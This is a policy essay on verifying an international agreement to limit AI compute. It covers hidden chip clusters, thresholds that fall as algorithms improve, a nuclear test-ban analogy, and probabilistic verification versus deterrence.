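Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan its supporters call "trustless" still requires each side to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist and core work on inspections either has not started or is behind schedule. Money is apparently not the obstacle, since Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The 1.4 percent can fairly be read as a forecast for a well-built inspectorate, which does not yet exist.

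In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which a hidden project could then download. *AI 2040* raises a similar concern. In a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, it describes a breakthrough that lets AI systems keep learning on the job, and says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

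One proposed remedy is for regulators to steer companies toward progress that comes from using more chips and toward algorithms that work only at very large scale, since neither would help a project with few chips. This seems sensible but hard to enforce, because researchers often can't tell in advance how well an idea will work on a smaller system.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, points out that the plan's stock of legal compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites an estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the initial stock would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A state that broke the agreement could also immediately use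 every dangerous algorithm that companies had published but regulators had banned.

A reader of the essay's LessWrong version replies that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. That makes 14 hours hard to believe, but the time available for detection could still fall from months to days. The danger is mainly in declared data centers, where nearly all the new chips would be. A hidden cluster that could not add chips would not speed up in this way, though it would benefit from the banned algorithms.

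The amount of hidden compute that matters also depends on whether legal AI development continues. One of the scenario's authors argues in the LessWrong discussion that a covert project with 100,000 chips, the size of the reference cluster, would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because the legal projects would stay far ahead. If the world had halted AI development and dismantled its chip factories, the same project might spend a decade improving its algorithms and end up a few years from superintelligence with no competitors.

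The critic who proposed dismantling the factories thinks espionage would uncover such a project more than 70 percent of the time. He also expects most chips to fail after about five years, with no replacements available. Chip failure would be a serious obstacle to a project that needs a decade, but it wouldn't stop a 90-day training run.

### Falling thresholds

For any fixed level of AI ability, the amount of compute that matters falls as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, a threshold that was right on the day of signing is 3³, or 27, times too high after three years. This table gives the number of H100s that would match the reference cluster's result in 90 days:

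| Years after signing | Threefold yearly gain | 1.5-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 13,000 |
| 8 | 15 | 3,900 |

After eight years at the faster rate, the cluster would fit under MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s. Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that in the long run, once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no agreement can rely on finding the chips.

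The eight-year figure is a long extrapolation. Some improvements in algorithms only help very large training runs, and an agreement that restricted research would presumably slow the rest. At a 1.5-fold annual gain, the cluster would take more than 21 years to shrink to 16 chips. Slowing the spread of new algorithms would therefore help inspectors a great deal, even though it wouldn't help them find buildings.

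Negotiators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites, and their confidence would fall unless their methods improved equally fast. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date. If the parties fear a rival's lead more than any particular AI capability, they could instead set the threshold as a share of all legal compute, so that it rises as legal compute grows.

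### How much doubt to accept

Governments argued about this kind of doubt in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

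A rough calculation supports him. If seismometers left 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random visits would have a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Neither would be much of a guarantee unless the inspectors could pick out the most suspicious tremors. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on AI could make a similar concession and limit only the large clusters that inspectors can reliably find.

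Daley also worries that inspections reveal secrets. For hidden compute, part of the risk is military, because a complete list of a state's data centers, with coordinates and power lines, would also be a list of targets. He adds that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also let them infer more of what a state wants to keep secret. This is a good reason to prefer narrow measurements, such as the power entering a closed room, over full access.

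He considers an agreement in which states give each other advance notice of large training runs without limiting them. Such an agreement might remain workable under more uncertainty than a ban, since a missed run would give the other side less warning but would not necessarily break a limit. But he concedes that a state expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have no reason to join.

Panda and James McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and the title of their essay, *Trust, but P(verify)*, frames verification as a matter of probability. They observe that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases as the stakes rise, citing America's lasting fear of a Soviet first strike.

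The estimates in AI 2040 show why it helps to think in probabilities. AI 2040 puts the chance that a project secretly reaches expert-level AI before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then at about 50 percent. A government that rejected the deal because inspectors could not certify complete absence would be rejecting it over the less likely failure. This argument is weaker if a single undetected project could give its owner permanent dominance, because a 10 percent chance of that might be too much for any government to accept. The argument also relies on the plan's own estimates.

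Some strategists hope to rely on deterrence instead of certification. Each state would threaten to sabotage, through cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centers, any rival AI project that became too dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects that rivals cannot observe enough of each other's progress for this to work.

His objection is strong for hidden clusters. A saboteur needs the address before the training run ends, whereas an inspectorate can still impose a penalty afterwards. A saboteur also has to know how capable the AI is, which it can't learn from satellite images or chip counts. The objection is weaker for the largest declared data centers, whose locations are public. Deterrence also doesn't require certain detection, since a 50 percent chance is enough when the penalty equals the gain. But a state that attacked on indicators alone would often hit the wrong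 target. Failing three independent tests is a good enough reason to demand an inspection but a poor reason to attack, because a site that had failed all three would still be innocent about one time in four.
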